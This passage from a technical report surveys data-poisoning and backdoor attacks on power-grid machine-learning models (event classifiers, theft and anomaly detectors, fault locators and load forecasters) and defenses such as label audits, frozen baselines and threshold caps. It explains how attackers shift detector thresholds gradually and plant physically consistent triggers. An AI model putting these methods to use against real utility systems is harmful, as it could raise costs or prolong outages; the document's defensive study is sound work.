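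The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. The simulated attacker knows the training data and the model, and inserts false events designed to move that boundary. The tests used features from real measurements and up to 30% false events. A curved boundary was more vulnerable than a straight one, although curved boundaries are attractive when the data is clean. Allowing more training errors also made the straight boundary more robust. Vulnerability also depended on the choice of measurements, and the least vulnerable pair of features compared reactive power at the first sensor with current and voltage at the second.

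Kamal and colleagues also propose a way to detect the attack. They train the classifier on the full set $S$ of 250 events, then repeatedly drop 40 random events and retrain on the remaining set $D$. $P(S,D)$ is the share of the feature space, the area of a plot of the two features, where the two classifiers disagree. The warning sign is the largest disagreement over all the random trials:

$$\Gamma = \max_D P(S,D).$$

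With 16% of events poisoned, $\Gamma$ was 5.4% over 100 trials, compared with 1.4% on the clean data. A standard outlier detector did much worse on the same data and marked many genuine events as suspicious.

The researchers say the method needs no ground truth, but someone still has to choose the threshold. They suggest 3 to 5%, which works here because they know both results. A utility with only one dataset would see 5.4% and have no way to tell whether that was unusual. It could calculate $\Gamma$ for an older set of events that it has already checked and compare the two values.

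They also claim that the method can estimate the number of poisoned events, because $\Gamma$ rises more slowly once the number dropped passes the number poisoned. The evidence for this is weaker. It consists of a single curve, and there is no obvious reason for the curve to bend at that point, since randomly dropping 40 events removes only about six of the 40 poisoned ones on average.

An attacker can also poison an event classifier without labels that look false. In *Feature Collusion Attack on PMU Data-driven Event Classification*, Ghasemkhani, Haridas and colleagues altered recordings so that they still looked like one kind of event but resembled another to a substitute model. The study used data from 23 sensors in the western US transmission grid, with 5,486 training events and 1,903 test events. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger in later inputs. It assumes the attacker has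 full access to the recordings and event logs, but not to the utility's model.

Adding 1,000 altered events, about 15% of the enlarged training set, reduced a random forest's accuracy from 93% to between 51% and 73%, depending on which kinds of event the researchers combined. An engineer who reviewed the altered recordings might agree with every label, so comparing the recordings with copies from the original sensors would be a better check.

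### Checking the labels

Random field inspections are the best place to start. A utility that makes 600 visits a month could reserve 60 for customers chosen by lottery from the whole customer list, whatever the detector predicts. This gives an unbiased estimate of how common theft is, as far as inspectors can recognize it, and reaches neighborhoods that earlier inspections neglected. *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Electricity Theft Detection Through Optimal Sample Selection* instead proposes choosing the customers whose labels would teach the model most. That can make better use of a limited budget, but the utility can't use the results directly as an estimate of the theft rate.

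The utility then draws a random sample of customers whom the training table lists as honest. The arithmetic is the same as for comparing random meters with the archive. If a share $p$ of the labels are false and every inspection gives the right answer, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ inspections is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 5% rate of false labels, 59 inspections give a 95% chance, because $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.049. The number needed depends heavily on the rate:

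| False "honest" labels | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If 59 visits find no false labels, a rate above 5% is unlikely, but the rate could easily be 2 or 3%. Finding three would suggest a rate of about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14%. The utility would need a larger sample to decide how much of its training data to distrust.

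Inspectors also miss some thefts. If they recognize only 70%, a true theft rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the utility needs 85 visits instead of 59. Visits should be unannounced, since customers can restore a meter before an appointment. Inspectors need to test the meter against a calibrated instrument, because the reprogrammed meters in Puerto Rico showed no physical damage.

Auditing labels by source can show where errors come from. For each label, the utility records whether it came from an inspection, an automatic rule or the absence of an inspection, along with the date and the crew. Suppose the utility randomly assigns 100 similar customers to each of two crews, and one finds 12 thefts while the other finds two. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The second crew may be taking bribes, but it may also have worse equipment, so a different crew should revisit some of the customers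 the second crew labeled "honest" before anyone makes an accusation. Staff should also match every change from "theft" to "honest" with a work order, which would expose someone who edited the table without visiting the customer.

Other evidence can help find suspect labels. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) uses no labels and compares customers' consumption patterns with the total for their area. A customer labelled honest but flagged by such a method is a good candidate for a visit. Area data also helped in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Without the records of unexplained losses in each transformer area, their detector found 22% of the confirmed thieves instead of 34%.

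Finally, the utility retrains the detector twice, once without the suspect labels and once without an equal number of labels chosen at random. It compares both new models with the original on customers whom trusted inspectors have checked and whom none of the models saw in training, with each model flagging the same number of customers. If the original model finds 40 of 100 verified thieves, the model without one crew's labels finds 52, and the model with random removals finds 41, the crew's labels were probably harming the detector. Random inspections alone may take years to supply that many verified thieves, since 300 visits would find only about nine at a theft rate of 3%. The utility can add thieves found by targeted inspections, but the comparison will then reveal less about the kinds of theft that those inspections miss.

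Removing labels can also do harm. The CTGAN–ENN method deletes "normal" customers who look too much like thieves. Some may be thieves, but others may be honest people with unusual habits, such as owners of holiday homes, and a detector trained without such people labeled as honest may learn to flag them as thieves. A less drastic option is to treat uninspected customers as unlabeled. *Detecting energy theft with partially observed anomalies* describes a detector trained on some confirmed thefts and unlabeled customers, so the utility doesn't have to assume that everyone it hasn't caught is honest.

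## Retraining anomaly detectors on data an attacker may have shaped

Most anomaly detectors learn what is normal from unlabeled past readings, so they have no labels for inspectors to check, as a theft detector does. If someone falsified those readings without setting off an alarm, the detectors will treat the false readings as normal.

### How a detector learns what is normal

Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned a detector that watches a neighborhood of 200 homes as a group. Its statistic compares two averages of the homes' consumption. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The harmonic mean is the number of homes divided by the sum of one over each home's consumption, so low readings affect it more. For each day $T$, the detector adds up the 24 hourly values of each mean and divides:

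$$Q(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{24} HM(t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{24} AM(t)}.$$

If two homes use 1 kW and 3 kW, the arithmetic mean is 2, the harmonic mean is 1.5 and the ratio is 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 kW from both readings lowers the ratio to 0.56, and adding 0.5 kW to both raises it to 0.84. (The real detector rescales the readings first, so its figures differ.)

The detector then sets two safe margins for each day of the year, $\mu(T) \pm \kappa\sigma$, where $\mu(T)$ is the average ratio for that day across the training years, $\sigma$ is the spread of the ratios and $\kappa$ is a multiplier. A ratio between the margins has a residual of zero. Otherwise, the residual is the distance to the nearest margin, with a minus sign if the ratio is too low. Because one unusual day is weak evidence, the detector adds up the residuals over a sliding window of days and raises an alarm if the sum falls below a lower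 threshold or rises above an upper one.

Suppose the upper margin is 0.77 and the upper threshold is 0.05. Ratios of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76 on three successive days have residuals of 0.01, 0.03 and 0, which add up to 0.04. A fourth day at 0.79 brings the sum to 0.06 and triggers the alarm. The detector learns its upper and lower thresholds from the accumulated residuals in its training data, so an attacker who can push the thresholds apart during training can falsify more readings later.

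### Five retrainings

A simpler detector shows how the thresholds can drift. It monitors the unexplained energy in the feeder comparison described earlier. At the end of each month, the utility sets the alarm threshold 10% above the highest daily value the detector accepted. The highest value in the first month is 100 kWh, so the threshold is 110 kWh. An attacker then falsifies the meters a little more each month, keeping the highest daily value at the current threshold, and the threshold rises by 10% each month.

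| Retraining | Highest value accepted | New threshold | Change since last retraining | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 kWh | 121 kWh | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 kWh | 133 kWh | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 kWh | 146 kWh | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 kWh | 161 kWh | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 kWh | 177 kWh | 10% | 61% |

Staff who compare each threshold with the previous one see a 10% change every time and may blame the weather. Removing flagged days before each retraining doesn't help, because the attacker never triggers an alarm. But a second detector, trained on the first month and never updated, would keep its threshold of 110 kWh and flag the first day that reached 121 kWh, in the month after the first retraining.

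This example favors the attacker, because a single high day is enough to raise the threshold. A threshold based on an average is harder to move. If the detector flags any day on which the statistic is more than a distance $d$ from the average of the last $n$ accepted days, the first falsified day at the limit moves the average by about $d/n$. Later falsified days move it more, because the limit rises with the average while honest days drop out of the window. With a 365-day window, moving the average by $3d$ takes about 20 months of daily falsification.

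If the attacker controls only a share $p$ of the days, the honest days pull the average back, and it settles at a distance of

$$c = \frac{p}{1-p}\,d$$

from its true value. For $p = 10\%$, that is one-ninth of $d$. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for attackers with full or limited control of the data. On a grid, however, someone who controls a tenth of the meters can usually alter part of every day's total. In that case $p$ is 100%, and the attacker is limited only by how far those meters can move the total.

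Slow poisoning is an old idea in computer security. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied an internet backbone detector that learned the main patterns in a week of traffic and flagged traffic that did not fit them. The attacker sent extra traffic along the route of a planned attack so that the detector would learn to expect large variations there. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. After a week of poisoning that added an average of 10% to the traffic on that route, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the later attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

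Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, called this the "Boiling Frog" method, after the folktale about a frog in slowly heated water. They tested it on synthetic traffic because six months of real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. This makes the result less realistic, but utilities face the same difficulty, since a detector cannot easily tell legitimate change from gradual poisoning. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, later studied gradual poisoning of neural networks that keep training while they monitor industrial control systems.

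### Two attacks on the neighborhood detector

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the detector on Pecan Street project readings from 2014 and 2015, tuned it on those from the first three months of 2016, and tested it on the rest of that year.

In the first attack, someone with access to the utility's database alters the accumulated residuals just before the detector learns its thresholds. This attacker knows the algorithm and picks the values that affect its training loss most. Versions of the attack changed from four to 40 stored numbers. A poisoning rate that counts altered meter readings would not include these changes. However, a utility that still has the original readings can recalculate the residuals and compare them with the stored ones.

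The second attack needs no knowledge of the detector. The attacker falsifies the readings of 20 to 70% of the meters, by an average of 50 to 300 watts each, from April 1 to June 30, 2014. Recalculating the residuals would not expose the attack, because the readings themselves are false.

Both thresholds moved, even though lowering the readings only reduces the ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 0.75 every spring and falsification lowers it to 0.65 in 2014. The two-year average becomes 0.70. With margins of 0.02 on either side, each false day in 2014 has a residual of −0.03 and each honest day in 2015 has one of +0.03. Over seven days these add up to −0.21 and +0.21, and the detector learns to tolerate both. An attacker who only lowered readings during training can then raise or lower them.

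### How the loss function changes the damage

To set the upper threshold, the training program looks for the number $\tau$ that best fits the positive accumulated residuals. The result depends on the loss function, which turns each error $s$, the difference between a residual and $\tau$, into a penalty. Squared loss is $s^2$ and absolute loss is $|s|$. The other two have a scale setting $\beta$:

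$$L_{\text{Huber}}(s) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 & \text{if } |s| \le \beta \\ \beta|s| - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad L_{\text{Cauchy}}(s) = \beta^2 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\beta^2}\right)$$

The second loss is also known as Cauchy-Lorentzian loss. The table uses $\beta = 1$. "Pull" is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly a record draws the threshold toward itself. The last two columns give the threshold for ten residuals. Eight of them are 1, and an attacker has raised the other two to 10.

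| Loss | Penalty for errors of 1 and 10 | Pull at 1 and 10 | Threshold | Threshold with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1, 100 | 2, 20 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Absolute | 1, 10 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Huber | 0.5, 9.5 | 1, 1 | 1.25 | 9.8 |
| Cauchy | 0.7, 4.6 | 1, 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

With squared loss, a record's pull grows with its distance. With absolute and Huber loss the pull stops growing, and with Cauchy loss it eventually shrinks, so a distant record has little effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues were surprised that Cauchy loss did better than the more familiar Huber loss, but the shrinking pull makes this result easy to understand. They tuned $\beta$ for Cauchy loss to 0.0002, while one version of the first attack raised residuals by 0.0156. At an error of that size, the pull is less than 3% of its maximum.

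The last column adds weights from quantile regression, which penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. The program multiplies the error by five whenever a residual lies above the candidate threshold. This raises the threshold, so fewer untampered days exceed it, but it also gives more influence to the high values that an attacker would plant. In the example, the two false records determine every threshold except the Cauchy one.

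Cauchy loss has a disadvantage too. If the two residuals of 10 came from a real heat wave, a threshold of 1.03 would cause a false alarm in the next one.

The experimental results support this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the impact of undetected attacks as the revenue lost to falsified meters at $0.12 per kWh. Cutting the readings of 120 meters by 100 watts each for 90 days, undetected, would cost the utility about $3,110. The paper's graphs compare the detectors over a range of attacks that stay inside the learned thresholds. Cauchy loss had the lowest impact or tied for it in each comparison, and unweighted Cauchy did at least as well as the weighted version.

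The other measure was the expected time between false alarms. A year with a single false alarm counts as 364 days.

| Detector | No poisoning | Falsified meters | Altered residuals, largest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, weighted | 364 days | 365 days | 364 days |
| Absolute, weighted | 364 days | 334 days | 340 days |
| Huber, weighted | 364 days | 314 days | 304 days |
| Huber, unweighted | 45.5 days | 253 days | 258 days |
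| Cauchy, weighted | 45.5 days | 115 days | 258 days |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 45.5 days | 104 days | 258 days |

Without poisoning, Cauchy loss produced a false alarm about every six weeks, while squared and absolute loss produced about one a year. Weighting made a large difference to Huber loss but very little to Cauchy. Eight false alarms a year may be acceptable for 200 homes, but a utility with 1,000 such neighborhoods would have about 8,000 to investigate.

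The two Cauchy detectors also raised fewer false alarms after poisoning than before. This makes sense, because wider thresholds let through more days of untampered data as well as more days of falsified data. If false alarms drop after a retraining, staff should check whether the detector can still catch an attack, even though they would normally welcome the drop.

These results come from one neighborhood and one round of training, so they do not measure how the damage builds up over repeated retrainings. The meter attack also requires control of 40 to 140 of the 200 homes' meters, which an insider or malware might gain but a few dishonest customers could not.

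### Detectors in the control room

Control rooms estimate the voltages and power flows in the network from many measurements, then use bad-data detection to discard measurements that don't fit. Some newer detectors learn from past data. A review by Agah and colleagues reports that Hong, Liu and colleagues (*A Poisoning Attack for Data-Driven Strategies in Power Systems*, 2023) used poisoning to manipulate such an algorithm. The review gives no figure for the effect, so it is little help in judging how exposed a particular control room is.

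*Robust Graph Autoencoder Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) covers a related kind of detector, which learns from labeled examples of false data injection. It reports that mislabeled training data can reduce the detection rate of existing models by up to 29%, while the paper's own model lost only 1.6 to 3.7%. The false labels come from attacks that nobody caught, just as uncaught thieves are labeled "honest" in a theft detector's training set.

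An attacker can also shift the control room's estimates gradually. Jolfaei and Kant simulated this with New York load patterns on a small test network, keeping each step small enough to pass the bad-data check. The manipulation happens at run time, but the shifted estimates can end up in the next training set. Jolfaei and Kant's proposed defense includes a paired t-test, which checks whether the average of many small differences is other than zero. Suppose staff match 30 days with comparable days from a trusted period, and the differences average 4 kWh with a standard deviation of 10 kWh. No single day looks unusual, but the average is $4/(10/\sqrt{30})$, or about 2.2, standard errors from zero.

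A widened threshold helps the attacker only if they falsify more data later. *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024) proposes a grid intrusion detector designed for both the poisoning and the later evasion, and notes that very few studies have considered the two together.

### Choosing how to retrain

Frequent retraining gives a patient attacker more chances to shift the detector. In the feeder example, 12 monthly retrainings could roughly triple the threshold, whereas one annual retraining could raise it by 10%. But a detector retrained once a year hasn't been trained on the charging of electric cars that customers bought since the last update, and may flag it for months. Agah and colleagues argue that grid models need fast, frequent updates as renewable output grows and extreme weather becomes more common. A utility that follows this advice needs stronger limits on what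 each update can change.

As with load forecasts, a longer training window dilutes false data if the threshold depends on an average, but not if it depends on the highest accepted value. Long windows also work poorly where rooftop solar is reducing load. If a feeder's midday load has fallen from 5 MW to 3 MW in three years, a detector trained on the whole period may accept anything between the two and so miss a false reading of 4.5 MW that a detector trained on recent months would catch.

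If the utility caps threshold movement at 2% per retraining, the threshold in the example would reach 121 kWh after five rounds instead of 177. But 2% a month still compounds to 27% a year, so the utility also needs a cap on the total change since the last verified baseline. These caps cause the most trouble when demand jumps. If a new data center requires a threshold 20% higher, the threshold would take ten retrainings to catch up under a 2% cap, and the detector would raise false alarms throughout. The utility knows in advance when a data center will connect and roughly how much power it will use, so an engineer can approve a single larger step and check it against the customer's meter.

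The frozen baseline should cover at least a full year, because a detector trained only on April data will flag July data as abnormal. The utility should choose a year that it has checked against independent measurements, since a poisoned baseline would make later poisoning look normal. When it approves a new baseline, it should keep the old one and compare new data with both. Otherwise an attacker can exploit a series of small baseline changes in the same way as a series of small threshold changes. A customer's request to delete their data may force the utility to recalculate a baseline, and staff should record that separately from changes in demand.

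Electric cars can make a frozen baseline very noisy. If ten homes each use 1 kW, the ratio of harmonic to arithmetic mean, before any rescaling, is 1. When one of them starts charging a car at 7 kW, the ratio falls to about 0.64, and falsely low readings would also lower it. It is therefore better to treat the frozen detector's alarms as a reason to review the live detector than to send a crew after each one. Records of new chargers and solar panels may explain a gap between the two detectors, but finding the cause can take further tests.

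An attacker can still influence a detector with frozen parameters if its scoring adapts while it runs. *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, by Madabhushi and Dewri, describes a household detector that predicts the next reading and divides its error by the average of all earlier errors. If the average error is 0.5 kW, an error of 2 kW scores 4, but if an attack raises the average to 1 kW, the same error scores 2. A utility that keeps a frozen detector for comparison therefore has to fix the divisor as well.

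Staff can run the same simulated attacks through the detector after every retraining. If last year's detector caught a 100-watt cut at a fifth of the meters and the new one catches nothing below 200 watts, the utility should keep the old detector running until staff know why. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker needs before a detector accepts an attack as normal. A utility can find a similar figure for its own detector by falsifying copies of its data for one week, then two, then four, and retraining each time.

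## Testing models for hidden triggers

Comparing an anomaly detector with a frozen copy of itself can expose gradual poisoning, but it may not reveal a backdoor, which has almost no effect until someone presents the trigger.

### How one model learns two behaviors

In the earlier load forecasting example, the true load is 1,000 MW at 20°C and rises by 20 MW per degree. Lowering ten of the 100 recorded loads, all ten at 30°C, by 120 MW each reduced the forecast for 35°C by 36 MW. Staff could eventually see this error on hot days.

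Now suppose the training table also contains a status code $s$, which is 0 in every honest record. The attacker sets it to 1 in the ten false records, and the utility fits

$$\hat y = a + bx + cs,$$

where $x$ is the temperature. The best fit is $a = 600$, $b = 20$ and $c = -120$, which matches all 100 records exactly. On an ordinary 35°C day the model correctly forecasts 1,300 MW. If someone sets the code to 1 that day, it forecasts 1,180 MW.

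Without a trigger, a model trained on both genuine and false records fits a compromise between them, which makes every hot-day forecast slightly wrong. A trigger lets the model fit both sets of records. The genuine records all have $s = 0$, so they don't affect the trigger's coefficient $c$, and ten more years of them would not weaken the backdoor. A long history of genuine data therefore protects much less against a backdoor than against an ordinary bias.

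Real triggers rarely have their own input column. A neural network combines its inputs in many ways, and the attacker looks for a combination that is rare in clean data. Clean records therefore have some influence on the model's response to the trigger, which may be why attacks usually work better at higher poisoning rates.

An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor if the test records don't contain the trigger. If the utility draws its test records at random from the poisoned archive, some may contain both the trigger and the false answer, and the test will count the model's answer as correct when it reproduces the false one.

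The table shows three hypothetical fault locators. The attacker wants a locator to answer "line 1" when the trigger is present. The tester runs each locator on 1,000 untouched recordings and on 500 recordings with the trigger added, none of which come from a real fault on line 1.

| Model | Correct on untouched recordings | Clean accuracy | "Line 1" on triggered recordings | Attack success rate |
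|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 5 of 500 | 1% |
| Backdoored | 945 of 1,000 | 94.5% | 490 of 500 | 98% |
| Trained on many random wrong labels | 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 10 of 500 | 2% |

The clean model's 1% is needed for comparison. If that model had also output "line 1" 490 times, the altered inputs would cause errors in any model, and the attack would be run-time manipulation rather than a backdoor. A researcher has both models and the trigger, but a utility usually has one model and doesn't know whether a trigger exists.

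### Fault location

Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, planted a backdoor in models that identify which transmission line has a fault. They simulated 1,642 cases on a standard test network with 68 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each case had one of 87 labels, 86 for fault locations and one for normal operation. The attacker could change training records and their labels, and wanted the model to output "location 1" whenever the trigger was present.

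At a poisoning rate of 10%, the average attack success rate was above 98.4% for all three models. Clean accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points for a fully connected neural network, 1.81 points for a convolutional network (which looks for local patterns in its inputs) and 9.31 points for a support vector machine. The test set had about 328 cases, so these losses mean roughly zero, six and 31 extra errors. A utility could easily overlook six extra errors, but 31 should prompt questions if it has an earlier model for comparison. Bai and colleagues think the support vector machine suffered most because it generalizes poorly.

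The labels would have been suspicious too. Ten percent of the training set is about 131 records, all relabeled as location 1. If the original cases were spread evenly over the classes, location 1 would end up with about 145 records and every other class with about 14. Anyone who counted the labels or compared them with repair reports would notice.

A more careful attacker would poison fewer records. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 13 records, the attack on both neural networks became much more successful as the trigger covered more of the inputs, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Thirteen extra records would roughly double the size of one class, which is much easier to miss than the increase at a higher poisoning rate.

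Jean and Kuniyilh studied a simulated distribution feeder with 123 buses. Their model compares a snapshot of the network with written descriptions of possible faults and picks the closest match. Accuracy on untouched data was 0.87 for the clean model and 0.84 for the backdoored one, a difference that staff might attribute to chance.

This attacker takes part in training. A program that generates the trigger learns alongside the fault model, and each adapts to the other. The result is therefore relevant to a dishonest supplier or a hostile participant in federated learning, where researchers have also studied triggers spread over a time window. It is less relevant to an outsider who edits an archive once. The poisoned records keep their true labels, so comparing labels with repair reports would not expose them.

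This attack's strength is hard to compare with that of Bai and colleagues' attack because Jean and Kuniyilh present its effect in charts of F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Low scores on triggered faults show that the model failed to identify them but can't be converted into an attack success rate. Running the clean model on the same triggered data would have shown how much of the failure came from the backdoor.

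### Triggers that obey the laws of power flow

A trigger also has to get past the control room's checks. Suppose 50 MW flows into a substation and two lines carry away 30 MW and 20 MW. If an attacker raises the 30 MW reading to 35 MW, the measured outflow exceeds the inflow by 5 MW, and bad-data detection may discard the reading before it reaches the fault locator.

A trigger respects power-flow laws if the altered readings together describe a state the network could be in. Power in must equal power out plus losses. The voltages at the two ends of a line must be consistent with the power it carries, and no value can exceed the equipment's limits. Bai and colleagues include all these conditions in their description of the attack.

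A check that only compares readings with each other can't distinguish a physically consistent trigger from a real change in the network. But the attacker has to control more sensors to keep the readings consistent. If they alter every reading at a substation but can't reach the meter at the far end of one line, the readings from the two ends won't match. A few well-protected meters, read over separate communication channels, can therefore make such a trigger much harder to create.

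The experiments don't show how hard it would be to produce the trigger by falsifying sensor readings. In the main runs, Bai and colleagues altered one of the 68 numbers given to the model. The software calculates each of these numbers from the voltages at a bus and its neighbors, so an attacker who can only reach the sensors may have to falsify several readings to change one input. Bai and colleagues explain how changes in sensor readings would carry through to the model, but they report no run in which a bad-data detector examined readings that carried the trigger.

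### Triggers in forecasting models

An attacker targeting a forecasting model chooses a shape for the forecast, such as a load that climbs for an hour and then falls back, because the model has no fixed list of answers to pick from. The model is trained to predict later readings from earlier ones, so the attacker can alter both the input and its answer by writing the trigger into the archive, followed by the chosen shape. The training program then cuts the history into overlapping windows, and the model learns that this shape follows the trigger. Once the model is in service, the attacker writes the trigger into the most recent readings, and the model forecasts the chosen shape regardless of what the real load will be.

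Researchers measure such an attack by its miss distance, the average gap between the triggered forecast and the shape the attacker chose. A smaller distance means a more successful attack.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, described what they believe was the first backdoor for models that forecast several time series at once. Their attack, BackTime, alters only the training data, and they tested it on traffic, weather and electrical transformer data, with forecasts 12 steps ahead. On one traffic dataset, the distance between the forecasts and the attacker's chosen shape fell from 35.6 for clean models to 17.5 for poisoned ones, while the error on untouched inputs rose from 17.3 to 18.2. The triggered forecasts were about as close to the attacker's shape as ordinary forecasts were to the truth. The comparison with clean models somewhat favors the attack, because those models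 received inputs without the trigger, so part of the change could come from the altered inputs themselves.

In BackTime, Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of time stamps in 30% of the series. Each insertion overwrites 11 consecutive readings, so the attack can alter up to a third of the time steps in the affected series, or about 10% of all values. A utility that compared its archive with an independent copy would therefore have far more false readings to find than if only 3% of time stamps were altered.

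*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to forecasts of up to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. Its attacker has much more control, because the victim sends its data and model design to an outside training service that the attacker runs. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, the miss distance was 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 for BackTime and 0.29 for BadTime, averaged over seven datasets and six kinds of model. Error on untouched inputs rose by less than 1%.

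BackTime's poor result at 96 steps matters to a utility because a day-ahead forecast in 15-minute steps is that long. An attacker who can only edit the archive may find it much harder to control a whole day's forecast than the next few steps.

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that can delay the trigger's effect by a different amount in each affected series. BackTime's shape begins immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every affected series. The paper mentions misleading a forecast of peak load as one possible use. Like BackTime, the newer attack requires access only to the training data.

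On weather data, one version of the new attack cut the average miss distance to 3.5, from 23.2 with BackTime. On hourly transformer data, the same version scored 2.22 against BackTime's 2.74, but another version did worse, at 2.90. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can train only one target shape at a time and transfers poorly between fields. Their forecasts were only 12 steps long, so in hourly data the delay is always less than half a day. Even so, an investigator who finds a strange evening peak in a forecast should examine the whole input window, since the cause may not be in the latest readings.

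### From a false forecast to grid operations

Unlike these three attacks, GridTroj, which Chen and colleagues tested in *Mind the Intention*, takes account of what an operator does with the forecast. It times and shapes the false forecast to disrupt a particular operating task. In the tests, forecasting models predicted the output of resources such as solar panels a day ahead, and a scheduling program made decisions from those forecasts. The researchers then applied the decisions to the true conditions.

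The tests used four simulated distribution networks, with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses, and three operating tasks. The table shows the average gap for each task, meaning how much worse the result was than the best possible one. A gap of 0.185 means the result was 18.5% worse.

| Operating task | What the operator tries to minimize | Clean forecaster | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
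| Voltage control | Energy losses and voltage penalties | 0.110 | 0.462 | 0.599 | 0.873 |
| Economic dispatch | Operating cost | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| Both combined, with electric car charging | Operating cost and penalties | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.199 | 0.278 |

Economic dispatch gives the clearest estimate of financial harm. In that task, the operator paid 1.3% more than the optimum with a clean forecaster and 18.5% more under attack. The voltage control figures don't measure money, so 0.873 doesn't mean that costs rose by 87%. Voltages outside the permitted range were still rare under attack, though their rate in the voltage control task rose from about 0.1% to 0.8%.

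Protecting most of the data may not be enough. The dataset had seven input series, and GridTroj did best when it altered three of them. When it altered only one, it still produced a gap of 0.224 in the combined task.

Two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at recognizing GridTroj's poisoned data. Simple physical checks were more useful against the older attacks, which sometimes produced solar output at night or wind power that didn't match the wind speed. GridTroj left almost no such signs. The poisoned models' average error on untouched inputs was 4% to 16% higher than a clean model's, a difference a utility would notice only if it had a clean model for the same network.

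GridTroj's forecasts deviated less from the truth than BackTime's but caused more harm. A battery example shows how this can happen. Suppose power costs $30 per MWh at noon and $300 in the evening, and the operator decides a day ahead how much to charge the battery. If the forecast overstates early evening solar output by 2 MWh, the operator stores 2 MWh too little at noon and has to buy that amount in the evening, which costs an extra $540. If the forecast instead overstates noon output by 5 MWh, the operator buys the missing energy at noon, and a short-notice surcharge of $10 per MWh adds only $50.

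*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) simulated run-time manipulation with Texas grid data. A 3% attack hardly changed the cost in most hours and even lowered it in some, but a few hours were extremely vulnerable. A utility that tests its own forecaster should therefore rank the hours by how much an error would cost, and look hardest for triggers that affect the most expensive ones.

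### Why the attacker needs access twice

To use a hidden trigger against a fault locator, an attacker may have to falsify old recordings, change their labels and then, perhaps a year later, alter several live measurements during a fault. The attacker must keep or regain access to both the training data and the live measurements without anyone noticing.

Someone who can falsify live readings may not need a backdoor, because they could manipulate the model at run time, which remains the simpler attack for most outsiders. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a run-time attack produced average gaps of 0.289, 0.103 and 0.140 in the three tasks, well below GridTroj's. But that attack targeted an older and less accurate type of forecaster, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the backdoor.

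An attacker can sometimes plant a trigger and later present it to the model through a single point of access. An intruder who controls a few sensors for long enough could plant the trigger in the live readings that enter the archive, then present it through the same sensors. A vendor that trains a forecaster and also supplies its weather feed has access to both the training data and the live inputs from the start. The access to live inputs can also be fairly limited. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker tampers with a few sensors or smart meters, falsifies their readings in transit or breaks into an upstream data feed.

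GridTroj probably best fits the case of the dishonest vendor. Chen and colleagues say the attacker doesn't need to know the forecaster's design or training settings, but their procedure trains the forecaster and the trigger generator together. They also assume, when describing the practical risk, that separate vendors may manage the forecasting models.

All of these attacks used simulated grids or stored datasets. The researchers generally placed triggers directly in the training data, whereas a false reading at a utility might first pass through validation, estimation and editing (VEE) or a historian's compression. Either could blur a trigger or replace part of it with estimates. A utility can test this by sending a harmless pattern through an isolated copy of its data pipeline and checking how much of the pattern remains.

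Operators also have safeguards that don't depend on the model. Protective relays normally disconnect a faulted line without waiting for a fault locator, so a wrong location is more likely to prolong the outage by sending the crew to the wrong place than to leave the line connected. Bai and colleagues suggest that their attack could contribute to cascading failures or blackouts, but they tested only the models' outputs.

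In the GridTroj case study on the 33-bus network, the false forecast overestimated solar output, so the operator charged the batteries too little, bought power at peak prices and interrupted electric car charging in the evening. The transformer and capacitor settings that control voltage did not change. The attack mainly raised costs if the operator could limit car charging in real time, but without that safeguard, the scheduling program could find no way to run the network within its limits.

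### What a buyer or reviewer can test

*CatBack* lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the data, changing the training code and altering the parameters of the finished model. A utility that trains its own model with its own code can concentrate on the data, but a buyer of a finished model has to consider all three and usually has much less to inspect.

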